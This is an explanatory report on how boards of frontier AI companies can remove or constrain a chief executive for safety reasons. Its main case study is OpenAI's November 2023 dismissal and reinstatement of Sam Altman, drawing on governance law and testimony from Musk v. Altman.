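# Safety-motivated board interventions at frontier AI companies

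## What a board can do to a chief executive, and how OpenAI's board was set up in 2023

A board intervention is an act by a company's directors that removes, overrules or constrains its chief executive. Directors usually intervene over money, strategy or misconduct. At a few developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), they may also intervene to protect a public mission. These companies' founding documents commit directors to some version of making advanced AI safe and beneficial, alongside profit or ahead of it. A director can therefore conclude that the chief executive is failing the mission even when the business is doing extremely well.

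The best-documented case is OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. In November 2023 its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned to the job within five days. People involved still disagree about how much safety concerns contributed to the dismissal. Much of the evidence comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a federal lawsuit brought against the company and its leaders by Elon Musk, a co-founder who left OpenAI's board in 2018. The trial took place in April and May 2026.

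### Why a developer's leadership counts as a safety matter

*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes how OpenAI currently decides whether a model is safe enough to release to the public. An internal advisory group assesses the model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then chief executive Sam Altman or a designated stand-in makes the decision. The procedure is company policy, so the leaders who apply it can also revise it.

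Some safety commitments can be kept only by a company's leadership. When OpenAI (2019) set up its commercial arm, it said it was willing to merge with another organisation that shared its values, even if investors got nothing, to avoid a race that would make safety hard to prioritise. Keeping that commitment would require a chief executive willing to give up the company's independence, or a board willing to insist on the merger.

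*Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* (Guest and Meaker, 2023) recounts how Altman toured the world in 2023 presenting the board as a check on himself. "The board can fire me, I think that's important," he told Bloomberg that June. After Altman was fired and then reinstated, the philosopher Toby Ord, who writes on existential risk, replied, "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad."

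Outsiders who try to evaluate a developer also have reason to care who runs it, because when they cannot inspect a decision, they have to judge the people making it. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well these companies are governed because they are required to publish so little about it. But a new chief executive inherits the same investors, rivals and staff as the old one, and may make much the same choices. How much leadership matters depends on how much discretion the chief executive has, which nobody has a good way to measure.

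### What directors owe, and to whom

Directors sit on the board and oversee the company, while officers, led by the chief executive, run it day to day. One person can do both jobs, as Altman did. OpenAI is a Delaware corporation, and the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* places every corporation's business under the direction of its board unless its charter provides otherwise. *The Delaware Way*, a guide on the state's website, lists hiring and firing executives among a board's ordinary decisions. A majority of directors can normally dismiss a chief executive without proving wrongdoing, though a contract may entitle the executive to compensation.

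Directors hold this power as fiduciaries, meaning that they manage something on behalf of others and must put those others' interests ahead of their own. Their two main duties are loyalty, which means not using the position for personal gain, and care, which means informing themselves before deciding and reading critically what management gives them. Courts enforce the duty of care lightly. Under Delaware's business judgment rule, a judge will not second-guess a decision that directors made carefully and in good faith, even if it turns out to have been unwise, provided that most of them had no conflicting interest in it. A board that dismisses a capable chief executive for a poor reason has therefore probably broken no law, and most of the serious obstacles to doing so come from outside the courts.

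The kind of organisation determines whose interests its directors must serve. In an ordinary company, they owe loyalty to the corporation and its stockholders, though they may never break the law for profit. They can stop a dangerous product, but they have to be able to justify the decision as good for the company and its owners, for example because the product may bring lawsuits or drive customers away.

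A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company with duties beyond serving its stockholders. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires its directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. The statute does not rank these interests. No Delaware court had ruled on what this duty requires until July 2026, when the Delaware Court of Chancery decided *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. vs Tilden Park Capital Management L.P* (2026). The case concerned a company that had raised money from two existing investors on terms that could increase their combined holding from about 25 percent to nearly 85 percent. Directors of an ordinary company who sell control must seek the best price for stockholders. The court held that directors of a public benefit corporation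 are not obliged to pursue that goal alone, because they must also weigh the other interests.

It also dismissed the case because, as *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026) explains, the statute protects any balancing decision that is informed, disinterested and not so irrational that no person of sound judgment would approve it. That standard would protect a board whether it delayed a profitable model over a safety worry or released it. Members of the public cannot sue over the balance. Only stockholders can, and together they must own at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. The law therefore allows directors of a public benefit corporation to intervene for safety but does very little to make them do so.

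A nonprofit has no owners. Its directors owe their duty to the organisation in light of its charitable purpose, even when it controls a business worth billions. David Schizer, an expert witness for Musk, told the *Musk v. Altman* jury that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is among such a board's most important tasks, and that dismissal is appropriate if the board finds the executive is not advancing the mission, as Piedmont Exedra reported. Although Schizer testified for one side, this part of his testimony is close to the textbook position. Because a nonprofit has no stockholders to complain, enforcement falls largely to state attorneys general. Delaware's attorney general spent months reviewing OpenAI's later restructuring and, according to Delaware News (2025), obtained commitments to keep the nonprofit's safety mission paramount before deciding not to object.

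The difference between the last two forms became a public dispute when OpenAI proposed turning its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation. Not For Private Gain, a campaign by researchers, academics and AI experts described in Lawfare, asked the attorneys general of Delaware and California to intervene. The campaign pointed out that OpenAI's existing operating agreement put the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit, while directors of a public benefit corporation would have no duty to do so. The text of the statute supports the campaign's point about directors' duties. In November 2023 OpenAI was still governed by the stricter operating agreement.

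### Removing, blocking and changing the board

Removing the chief executive is the quickest and bluntest intervention. It takes one vote, but it changes who makes every later decision, including decisions on matters nobody was worried about. The board then needs a successor whom the staff will follow and investors will keep funding, and the bylaws can't guarantee that it will find one.

A board can block a decision, such as the release of a model, and leave the chief executive in office. This is more proportionate than dismissal when the worry concerns one product, but it is harder for the directors. They have to learn of the decision before it takes effect and understand it well enough to object, usually with information that management has prepared. OpenAI's nonprofit now has a Safety and Security Committee that can halt a release, and *Not For Private Gain* (2026) regards its authority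 as an effective right of approval. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, by the law professors Fan and Nguyen, proposes requiring AI startups to have a board committee on security and safety. The OpenAI bylaws on public file from before 2023 contain nothing so specific, but they put all the corporation's activities under the board's ultimate direction, which was enough for the directors to stop a release if they heard about it in time.

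Changing who sits on the board can matter more than either, though it looks milder, because it determines who wins the next vote. In an ordinary company, stockholders with a majority of the shares can usually remove directors with or without cause, so a board that defies its largest investors may not last long. A nonprofit corporation has "members" instead of stockholders, and its bylaws can make the directors themselves the members. Such a board chooses its own successors, and no outside group can vote it out. This insulates it from investors, but it also lets a bare majority of directors expel the minority, whichever side the chief executive is on.

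### OpenAI's structure in November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. By 2019 its leaders had decided they needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff, more than they expected donors to give. To raise money from investors without giving them control, they created a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a cap, and anything above it would go to the nonprofit. The cap for the first round was 100 times the investment, so someone who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion.

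*Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) describes how OpenAI's nonprofit controlled its commercial entities. The nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., wholly owned a small management company, OpenAI GP LLC, which managed the commercial entities, including the one in which Microsoft held its stake. Whoever controlled the nonprofit's board therefore controlled the whole structure. Investors signed documents warning that the company might never make a profit and that it would be wise to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". The nonprofit also had tax reasons to keep control, because a federal appeals court had ruled that when a charity keeps control of a partnership, courts presume that the partnership mainly serves the charity's purposes.

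OpenAI also tried to limit directors' financial conflicts of interest. Under the 2019 rules, only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the capped-profit company at any one time, and only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

Microsoft was by far the largest investor. It had committed $13 billion by 2023, and Aprill and colleagues put its share of the commercial company at 49 percent. *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a decision by the British merger regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, states that Microsoft could vote only on matters of the kind that typically protect a financial investor and could not appoint a director at any level. Its earlier agreements had included a right to name one director of the nonprofit, but Microsoft never used it, and the 2023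 agreements dropped it. The directors therefore did not need Microsoft's consent to dismiss Altman, as *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* (Confino, 2023) reported three days after the dismissal.

The structure gave Microsoft no vote, but it did not make OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft. Microsoft was the exclusive supplier of the computing power on which OpenAI trained and ran its models, and it held a broad licence to OpenAI's technology. Microsoft acknowledged to the Competition and Markets Authority that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI's policy since 2019.

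Departures earlier in 2023 had left six directors, three of them executives:

| Director | Position in November 2023 |
|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI |
| Greg Brockman | President of OpenAI and chairman of the board |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist of OpenAI |
| Adam D'Angelo | Independent; chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer website |
| Tasha McCauley | Independent; technology entrepreneur |
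| Helen Toner | Independent; Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University |

None of the three independent directors held equity in OpenAI. Acting against Altman required four of the board's six votes, so the independent directors needed the support of at least one executive.

OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which the nonprofit filed with California's attorney general, includes bylaws that set out how such a majority can act. The directors are the corporation's only members, and only members can remove a director, with or without cause. Members can act without a meeting or prior notice if as many of them sign a written consent as would be needed to pass a vote with every member present. On a board of six, four directors could therefore remove one of the other two without telling either of them until afterwards.

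Dismissing a chief executive is a separate act under the same bylaws, and it appears harder to keep quiet. The board can remove any officer without cause, but it must either hold a meeting, with at least 48 hours' notice to each director, or get every director's written consent. Because Altman was a director, he would have had to receive notice of the meeting or sign his own dismissal. The other four directors could avoid this by first removing both Altman and Brockman from the board in writing. They would then be the entire board and could dismiss the chief executive at once by written consent. If they removed only Altman, they would still need Brockman's signature.

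That reading assumes that the rules had not changed by 2023. At least one probably had, because the filed bylaws allow no more than seven directors and OpenAI listed eight in March 2019. The central power seems to have survived, though. During the crisis, The Economist, in *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say*, cited the bylaws of January 2016 as letting a majority add or remove board members.

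### The removal and return, 17 to 29 November 2023

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board. OpenAI (2023) said they did so because he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Brockman from the board, and he left the company the same day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. On 19 November, the board chose Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, to replace her. On 20 November, Microsoft offered Altman and Brockman jobs, and nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the directors resigned. Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return under a new board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo. On 29 November, Altman and Taylor confirmed the arrangement to staff in *Sam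 Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board* and added that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the board.

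## How safety concerns reached the directors

OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman for a lack of candour, accusing him of withholding or misstating facts they needed. To conclude this, they needed information from people other than Altman, and part-time directors have few such sources. D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner all had work elsewhere. In a deposition (sworn questioning before a trial) on 1 October 2025, Sutskever recalled seeing McCauley at the company about as often as the board met, and he thought Toner had not come to every meeting in person. Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, drew out these details, presumably to make the directors look disengaged, though the same details would fit outside directors at many companies.

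Outside directors get most of their information from papers prepared by management and from people who report to the chief executive. They can question this information, but they have no easy way to notice omissions. In finance, an external auditor partly makes up for this by checking the accounts independently. In 2023, US law required no comparable check on the safety of AI models.

Directors also could not simply compare a model's results with an accepted standard, because there was no clear-cut way to test for safety. Toner testified in *Musk v. Altman* that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry", according to live coverage of the trial by Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026). A director could still ask whether the company had carried out its own review, but the answer would usually come from the chief executive.

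Toner came to think she could not rely on those answers. Fortune (2024) reported that she said on a podcast in May 2024 that Altman had for years withheld information, misrepresented events at the company and in some cases lied outright to the board. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reported McCauley's testimony that she had worried about whether Altman was forthcoming enough for OpenAI's unusual structure to function. When directors heard about decisions only afterwards, they had little chance to use their authority over them.

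When Altman testified on 12 May 2026, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo cited seven former OpenAI officials who had called him untrustworthy and a former director who had described a "toxic culture of lying", DW reported. Altman denied being dishonest and called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman makes a high-stakes appearance in his court bout* (2026). His denial covers every allegation in this section, but it is too general to explain any of them.

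Before they removed Altman, the directors tried to add a member who could judge safety questions independently. They considered four AI safety specialists: Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) quotes a deposition, unsealed in January 2026, in which Toner agreed that Altman had dragged his feet and contributed significantly to a deadlock over the appointment. She recalled that he generally proposed people with commercial startup backgrounds. That preference isn't suspicious in itself, since the board also oversaw a fast-growing business. The search failed, and the directors went into autumn 2023 without a safety specialist independent of management.

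### What the directors learned without Altman

Some information reached the board by luck. D'Angelo was at a dinner where founders and investors asked about the structure of the OpenAI Startup Fund, a $175 million fund that invested in young companies. He emailed the board about it, and in the exchange that followed the directors learned that Altman owned the fund. Toner testified that this worried them because Altman was supposed to have no financial interest in OpenAI and had not told them he owned the fund. Altman said he did not benefit from it, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an account by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. The fund had nothing to do with safety, but the episode gave the directors reason to wonder what else they did not know.

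The directors also found discrepancies by talking to one another. In April 2023, Altman emailed the board to suggest that D'Angelo should leave because of a conflict of interest, and Brockman added that D'Angelo was causing communication problems inside OpenAI. Toner persuaded Altman to discuss those problems with D'Angelo first. She later learned that Altman had not tried to resolve them.

On another occasion, Altman allegedly told a director that McCauley thought Toner should obviously leave the board. McCauley testified that this misrepresented her. She had first-hand knowledge of what she had said, but she knew of Altman's alleged remark only from someone else's report.

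Senior executives were the most important channel. Toner testified that the process leading to the removal began when Sutskever contacted her with serious concerns about Altman. Sutskever said he had not dealt with her or McCauley very often in 2023, although he and Toner had served on the board together for years. As a director who worked at the company every day, he was an obvious link between the staff and the independent directors. But he also worked under Altman, which gave him a reason to be careful about what he passed on.

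Murati had no seat on the board, but she too told directors about her doubts about Altman. According to Hagey, she, Sutskever and Toner began documenting his actions. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* reports Toner's testimony that Murati and Sutskever supplied the documentation behind the board's decision.

### The Sutskever memo

Sutskever wrote his memo because the independent directors had asked him for evidence. He had already described his concerns to them in conversation when one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. He replied with a 52-page memo. On its first page, he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Sutskever confirmed in court on 11 May 2026 that he had written the memo.

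In the memo, Sutskever argued for a conclusion he had already reached. When Molo asked what action he had thought appropriate, he answered, "Termination." He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but did not think it feasible until several directors left in 2023. The memo's contents may still have been true, but the directors read only one side of the case, with material selected by Sutskever to support removal and no reply from Altman.

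Most of the passages that lawyers raised in the deposition concern how Altman managed people. One section, headed "Pitting People Against Each Other", includes a conflict between Murati and Daniela Amodei, and another involving Amodei's brother Dario, who had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever considered Dario Amodei's conditions unfair, but complained that Altman had neither accepted nor rejected them. The Amodeis later left and co-founded Anthropic.

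Another section accuses Altman of setting Jakub Pachocki, a senior researcher, against Sutskever. "Subtle Retaliation in Response to Mira's Feedback" covers what happened after Murati criticized Altman, and the memo reproduces her written review of him. Of these sections, only "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB" is about a safety procedure. Jason is Jason Kwon, OpenAI's general counsel, and the DSB was the deployment safety board, the joint OpenAI and Microsoft body that reviewed models before release.

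Sutskever had witnessed part of the Pachocki episode himself. He testified that Altman had told him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. For much of the rest, he relied on Murati, who had given him most, or possibly all, of the screenshots. He "fully believed" what she told him.

Some of the stories that reached the directors had passed through several people. Sutskever wrote that Y Combinator, the startup investor that Altman used to lead, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive. The directors therefore received the story at least third-hand, and Sutskever had not checked it with Lightcap. Sutskever also wrote that the payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman. That came from Murati as well, and he did not ask Brockman about it.

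The number of allegations in the memo is therefore a poor measure of their independent support. If Murati had misunderstood Altman or disliked working for him, the same error or bias could affect many entries. Screenshots reduce this problem because they preserve what people wrote at the time, but someone still chose which messages to save and what context to give them.

Sutskever also tried to keep the memo from reaching Altman. He sent it only to the independent directors, in a disappearing email, because he feared it would leak. He testified that if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". Sutskever probably showed the final version to Murati, but to nobody else at OpenAI. The secrecy made it safer for him to write frankly about his boss, but it also meant that nobody likely to dispute the memo read it before the directors did.

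Sutskever also wrote a similar memo criticising Brockman and sent it to the board, but much less is known about it. At the deposition, Musk's lawyers complained that they had never received a copy, and Sutskever's lawyer replied that they had never asked for one. They had not settled the dispute when the questioning ended.

### Whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a safety review

One allegation can be traced from the original conversation to testimony in court. It concerns whether the deployment safety board had to review GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023.

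Murati said Altman told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided the model did not need to go before the board. She then checked with Kwon. Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026) quotes her as saying that what Kwon and Altman were saying "were not the same thing". Murati gave Sutskever screenshots about the exchange, which he put in the memo that the independent directors read. McCauley later confirmed under oath that Altman's alleged misrepresentation was among the incidents that led to his removal, adding that "we saw screenshots to that effect".

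Murati gave her own sworn account in a deposition that lawyers recorded in 2025 and played to the jury on 6 May 2026. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth about the legal department, she answered "no", Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury*. News reports of her testimony refer only to a new model. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* identifies it as GPT-4 Turbo, citing the New Yorker, which fits both the memo and McCauley's answer.

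Murati is a first-hand witness to what Altman and Kwon each told her, so her testimony is good evidence that their accounts conflicted, and the screenshots can support it. She knew what the legal department had told Altman only through Kwon, so her evidence on that point is hearsay. Altman might have misunderstood a lawyer, or spoken to one other than Kwon. Calling his statement a lie requires inferring that he knew it was wrong. Murati, who knew both men and had heard both accounts, drew that inference.

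Sutskever was much further from the events. Under Eddy's questioning, he said that he had never spoken to Kwon about the matter and did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the deployment safety board or whether Altman had supported or opposed a review. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said. "But back then, I thought I knew it." He had changed his mind because he recognised that his confidence came from someone else's account, not because he had learned new facts about Altman.

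Judging by Eddy's questions, OpenAI responded by attacking this sourcing. She asked whether Sutskever knew that Kwon had been disturbed by his discussions with Altman, and Sutskever could only say that he had heard it from Murati and believed it. This was an effective criticism of the memo, but it does much less damage to Murati's own testimony, which did not depend on Sutskever. In her questions, Eddy also offered no alternative account of what the lawyers had told Altman.

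Murati testified that she made sure the model went through the safety board anyway, according to AI Directory. If so, the disagreement did not lead to the release of an unreviewed model. It matters mainly for what it suggests about Altman's honesty with the people responsible for carrying out reviews. The directors announced that Altman had not been candid with them, but the person he allegedly misled here was an executive. The incident therefore supports their charge only indirectly, by suggesting that they should not take his word on safety procedures either.

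Murati described a similar but wider problem. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) quotes her concern about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". When a lawyer asked whether she had found him candid by autumn 2023, she paused for a long time and said, "Not always." She also testified that he had undermined her as chief technology officer and pitted executives against each other.

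However, she called her criticism "completely management related" and said she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive. This makes her account harder to dismiss as an attempt to justify his removal, although she had supplied material for the case against him and had interests of her own. She was the main source for the memo, but she did not publicly endorse the conclusion Sutskever drew from her evidence.

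### GPT-4's features, the test in India and ChatGPT

Three other safety-related complaints concern what Altman told the board or failed to tell it. McCauley confirmed all three in her deposition, mostly by answering "yes" to a lawyer's description of each incident, so wording such as "failure to disclose" is the lawyer's.

The most serious case dates from the winter of 2022. By Hagey's account, Altman told the board that the deployment safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that the safety board had approved only one. If this is accurate, Altman gave the directors false information about a safety review in answer to a question that it was their job to ask.

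McCauley's testimony about what Altman told the board is first-hand, since she was one of the directors he was informing. The public version of the claim about the approvals is hearsay, because it rests on what Toner found out afterwards. That claim should be easy to settle from the safety board's records of what it approved and when, but those records would not show whether Altman knew his statement was wrong. He may have been careless, or have confused an expected approval with one already given. His general denial of dishonesty is consistent with either explanation.

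Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without approval from the deployment safety board, and Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors. The test suggests that the review process had a serious weakness, because one of the two companies that ran it could apparently bypass it. Microsoft seems primarily responsible for skipping the review. The strength of the complaint against Altman depends on when he learned of the test and whether he had a reasonable chance to inform the directors.

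There is little public evidence on whether Altman concealed the test. The directors could say from their own experience that he had not told them about it. They had no first-hand knowledge of the test itself, so their account of it is hearsay unless they saw records from OpenAI or Microsoft. McCauley's answer establishes that the incident influenced her view of Altman, but not that he concealed it. Altman's general denial doesn't address the timing.

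The best-attested case is the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which Toner testified she found out about from screenshots on Twitter. She was not surprised, Robertson and colleagues reported, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things". She concluded that Altman was not motivated to help the board oversee the company. Shivon Zilis, then also a director, testified that the "entire board" had expressed extreme concern about the lack of communication, and that this was the first concern about Altman she raised internally. Zilis now works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him, so her testimony alone would warrant some caution. But Toner and McCauley support her on the central fact, and both knew first-hand whether Altman had told them about the release.

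The significance of the missing notice is less clear. The phrase "entire board" cannot be literally right, because the board included Altman and other OpenAI executives, among them Sutskever and Brockman. If Sutskever and Brockman knew of the launch beforehand, they did not make sure that Toner knew. The failure was therefore probably not Altman's alone, though as chief executive he was most clearly responsible for informing the board.

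Another possible explanation, and a fairly innocent one, is that OpenAI's managers thought the release of ChatGPT was too minor to need the directors' attention. It was a free research preview that used a model from the existing GPT-3.5 series, and Altman's defenders can reasonably say that few people foresaw how large it would become. This explains the failure to tell the board about ChatGPT better than it explains the general pattern that Toner described. A board responsible for deciding whether AI products serve a public mission would presumably want to hear about even a modest public chatbot before launch. Nothing in the testimony suggests that the directors would have stopped the launch if they had known about it.

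### How far to trust second-hand knowledge

When Eddy asked whether it had been a mistake to rely on second-hand knowledge, Sutskever said that it can be very useful but is "an invitation for further investigation". He said he had learned the "critical importance" of first-hand knowledge in such matters.

This is sound advice for someone writing a memo like his. He knew Murati had said that Altman misrepresented the lawyers' view, and he could have reported her statement instead of treating the misrepresentation itself as something he knew. The directors would then have seen at once that they needed to hear from Murati and Kwon. He did record how the Y Combinator story had reached him, so a reader could judge it accordingly.

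In the memo, Sutskever also suggested that the directors investigate further by talking to Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, and he named another colleague, Peter Welinder, as a witness. He did not know of any director who had followed up on these suggestions. So any fault lay partly with the directors, not only with Sutskever for passing on second-hand claims. Staff who report concerns to a board will often have incomplete knowledge, and directors would hear about very little if staff had to prove everything first. Directors have the authority to demand records and question witnesses.

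Investigating would have been risky, however, because each interview would have alerted another of Altman's employees. Sutskever expected Altman to shut the discussions down if he heard of them, and the directors might have lost their chance to act. But they could have gone through the GPT-4 Turbo evidence closely with Murati at less risk, since she was already helping them, and a request for the deployment safety board's approvals would have looked like routine oversight.

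Murati's later testimony supports the memo's central claim about GPT-4 Turbo, but it does not show that Sutskever's method was reliable, because he accepted the stories about Y Combinator and Stripe on the same basis. Including those stories alongside better-supported allegations also made the whole memo easier to attack, as Eddy demonstrated.

The directors had some reason to believe the memo, because it described behaviour towards executives similar to what they had experienced themselves. They had learned about ChatGPT from the internet, and had been told that three GPT-4 features had approval when, by Toner's account, only one did. These experiences justified giving the memo credence to some extent, though people who already distrust someone are also likely to examine new accusations less carefully.

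How much more evidence the directors needed depends on what they were trying to establish. If the question was whether Altman had lied about GPT-4 Turbo, they should have heard from Kwon and Altman. Toner said the decision was based on "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than a single cause. A board can lose confidence in a chief executive without proving any particular lie, because it has to rely on that person's word every day. But the more such a pattern depends on one colleague's reports, the more useful it is to check a few of them before acting.

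## How the directors decided on removal and announced it

Sutskever considered removing Altman for a year or more, but for most of that time he did not have the board votes to do it. When Eddy asked him in his deposition what he had been waiting for, Sutskever replied, "That the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam."

### How three departures changed the count

OpenAI's board had nine members in early 2023. Three then left, and nobody replaced them: Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist; Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman; and Zilis, who resigned after Musk launched a rival AI company, xAI, according to WIRED's *I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me*.

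A majority of the nine-member board was five votes, so Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner would have needed one more vote, from Hoffman, Hurd or Zilis. Once any two of those three had left, the board had seven members and four votes were enough. Four was still a majority after the third left and the board had six members.

thezvi, in *OpenAI #12*, a commentary on Hagey's reporting, counts five of the nine as loyal to Altman without including Sutskever, and calls it a remarkable blunder to let three of them leave without electing successors. The three must be Hoffman, Hurd and Zilis. Zilis fits the description poorly, since she testified that she had complained about how little the board heard from management. In any case, Altman's chance to fill the seats did not last. With six directors left, the three independents could block any nominee they disliked, even if Sutskever voted with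 Altman and Brockman. The two sides argued over the empty seats for months, according to Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Inside OpenAI’s crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*, a New York Times reconstruction that draws on interviews with more than 25 people.

The independent directors also had reason to worry about their own seats. Brockman testified that he had supported removing Toner. He had also wanted D'Angelo to leave, or at least stay out of some decisions, after Quora launched a chatbot that competed with ChatGPT. In October 2023, Toner angered Altman by publishing a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. Sutskever discussed her removal with Altman and at one point supported it.

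Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist whom Willison (2023) quoted on 22 November, argued that expelling Toner would have given Altman a temporary majority, which he could have used to appoint friendly directors and keep control permanently. If this is right, the independent directors could not safely wait. But Altman would have had that majority only with Sutskever's support. On the remaining five-member board, Sutskever could have joined Altman and Brockman to fill the empty seats, or joined D'Angelo and McCauley to dismiss Altman. The independents' reliance on Sutskever, who had recently been willing to see one of them expelled, was probably a better reason to hurry than the vote count alone.

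### A secret vote

*Sam Altman May Control Our Future* (2026), a New Yorker investigation, reports that the four directors secretly discussed for weeks whether Altman and Brockman were fit to run the company. On the afternoon of 16 November, they joined a 15-minute video call from Washington, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area and voted one by one to dismiss Altman. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* reports that the four also signed a document that day ending his employment and naming Murati interim chief executive. Acting in writing helped them keep the decision secret, because a formal meeting would have required notice to Altman.

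That evening, Sutskever arranged a call with Altman for the next day. Altman joined at about noon from Las Vegas, where he was attending a Formula One race, and all four directors were on the line. Sutskever read out a brief statement that Altman no longer worked for OpenAI, according to an extract from the New Yorker investigation on Readwise. Altman asked, "How can I help?" and promised to support an interim chief executive, but changed his mind within hours. The directors had voted without giving him a chance to answer the allegations.

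The directors kept the plan secret because they feared that Altman would rally his network against them if he found out. According to thezvi's reading of Hagey's account, they also wanted to protect Murati as a source.

The directors were right about Altman's network. On 18 November, more than two dozen supporters gathered at his house to lobby for his return. Secrecy could protect the directors only until they announced the decision. After that, they needed other people to accept it, but in the preceding weeks they had made sure that almost nobody knew enough to do so.

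The directors did not question the witnesses Sutskever had named in his memo. When Eddy asked Sutskever why he had not spoken to people such as Diane Yoon, who had sat in on meetings between Murati and Altman, he said, "It didn't occur to me." He also did not recall the directors discussing whether to interview them. Some of the gaps in their evidence were therefore probably oversights, rather than gaps they knowingly accepted to keep their plan secret.

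Giving Altman a hearing might not have changed any votes, but it would have shown the directors which facts he disputed. For instance, they had concluded that he misrepresented McCauley's view of Toner. After the dismissal, an OpenAI spokesperson said that McCauley's version differed significantly from Altman's recollection. If the directors had known about the disagreement earlier, they could have established who heard what before relying on the episode.

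Microsoft learned of the dismissal minutes before the public did, when Murati called its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, then called Murati to ask for the board's reasons, but she had none to give. He next asked D'Angelo whether Altman had done anything nefarious. D'Angelo said "No" and otherwise spoke in generalities. His answer was probably honest, but it gave Nadella no reason to side with the board. *Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO* (Robison, 2023) reported that Microsoft's shares fell 1.7 percent that day, reducing its market value by nearly $47 billion.

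There were reasons for telling Microsoft so late. Microsoft had no right to be consulted, Nadella might have warned Altman, and news that could move a listed company's share price is awkward to share in advance. But the directors could have prepared a fuller explanation for Nadella, who was certain to call.

The directors had also done little to prepare OpenAI's own managers. Apart from Murati, the management team learned of the dismissal from the public announcement, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way". If he believed that, he would have seen little need to win them over beforehand.

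### The alternatives to immediate removal

The directors could have first warned Altman in writing that he would lose his job unless he reported every planned release and every decision of the deployment safety board. If he had then broken those terms, they would have had a ground for dismissal that anyone could understand. But they might not have noticed a breach, since they had discovered several earlier omissions by luck. A warning would also have put Altman on guard while he and Brockman still had votes on the board.

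Murati's experience gave little reason to expect Altman to take criticism well. In September 2022 she wrote a list of complaints about his management, which she apparently gave to him, and asked him to raise his concerns with her directly. According to thezvi's summary of Hagey, Altman responded by bringing the head of human resources to their one-to-one meetings until she said she would not share her feedback with the board. If the directors knew this, they could reasonably have expected that Murati, their best source, would stop talking to them if they warned Altman.

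A formal inquiry would have addressed the weakness of the directors' evidence. Outside lawyers could have interviewed Murati, Kwon and the people named in the memo, and compared their accounts with the safety board's records. OpenAI's next board commissioned such an inquiry from WilmerHale, and it lasted until March 2024. In autumn 2023, the directors could hardly have kept such a long investigation secret. If they had investigated openly while Altman was in office, his subordinates would have had to give evidence about someone who controlled their careers, and he would have had months to win back Sutskever. A week-long investigation of three or four documented incidents would have been much less risky.

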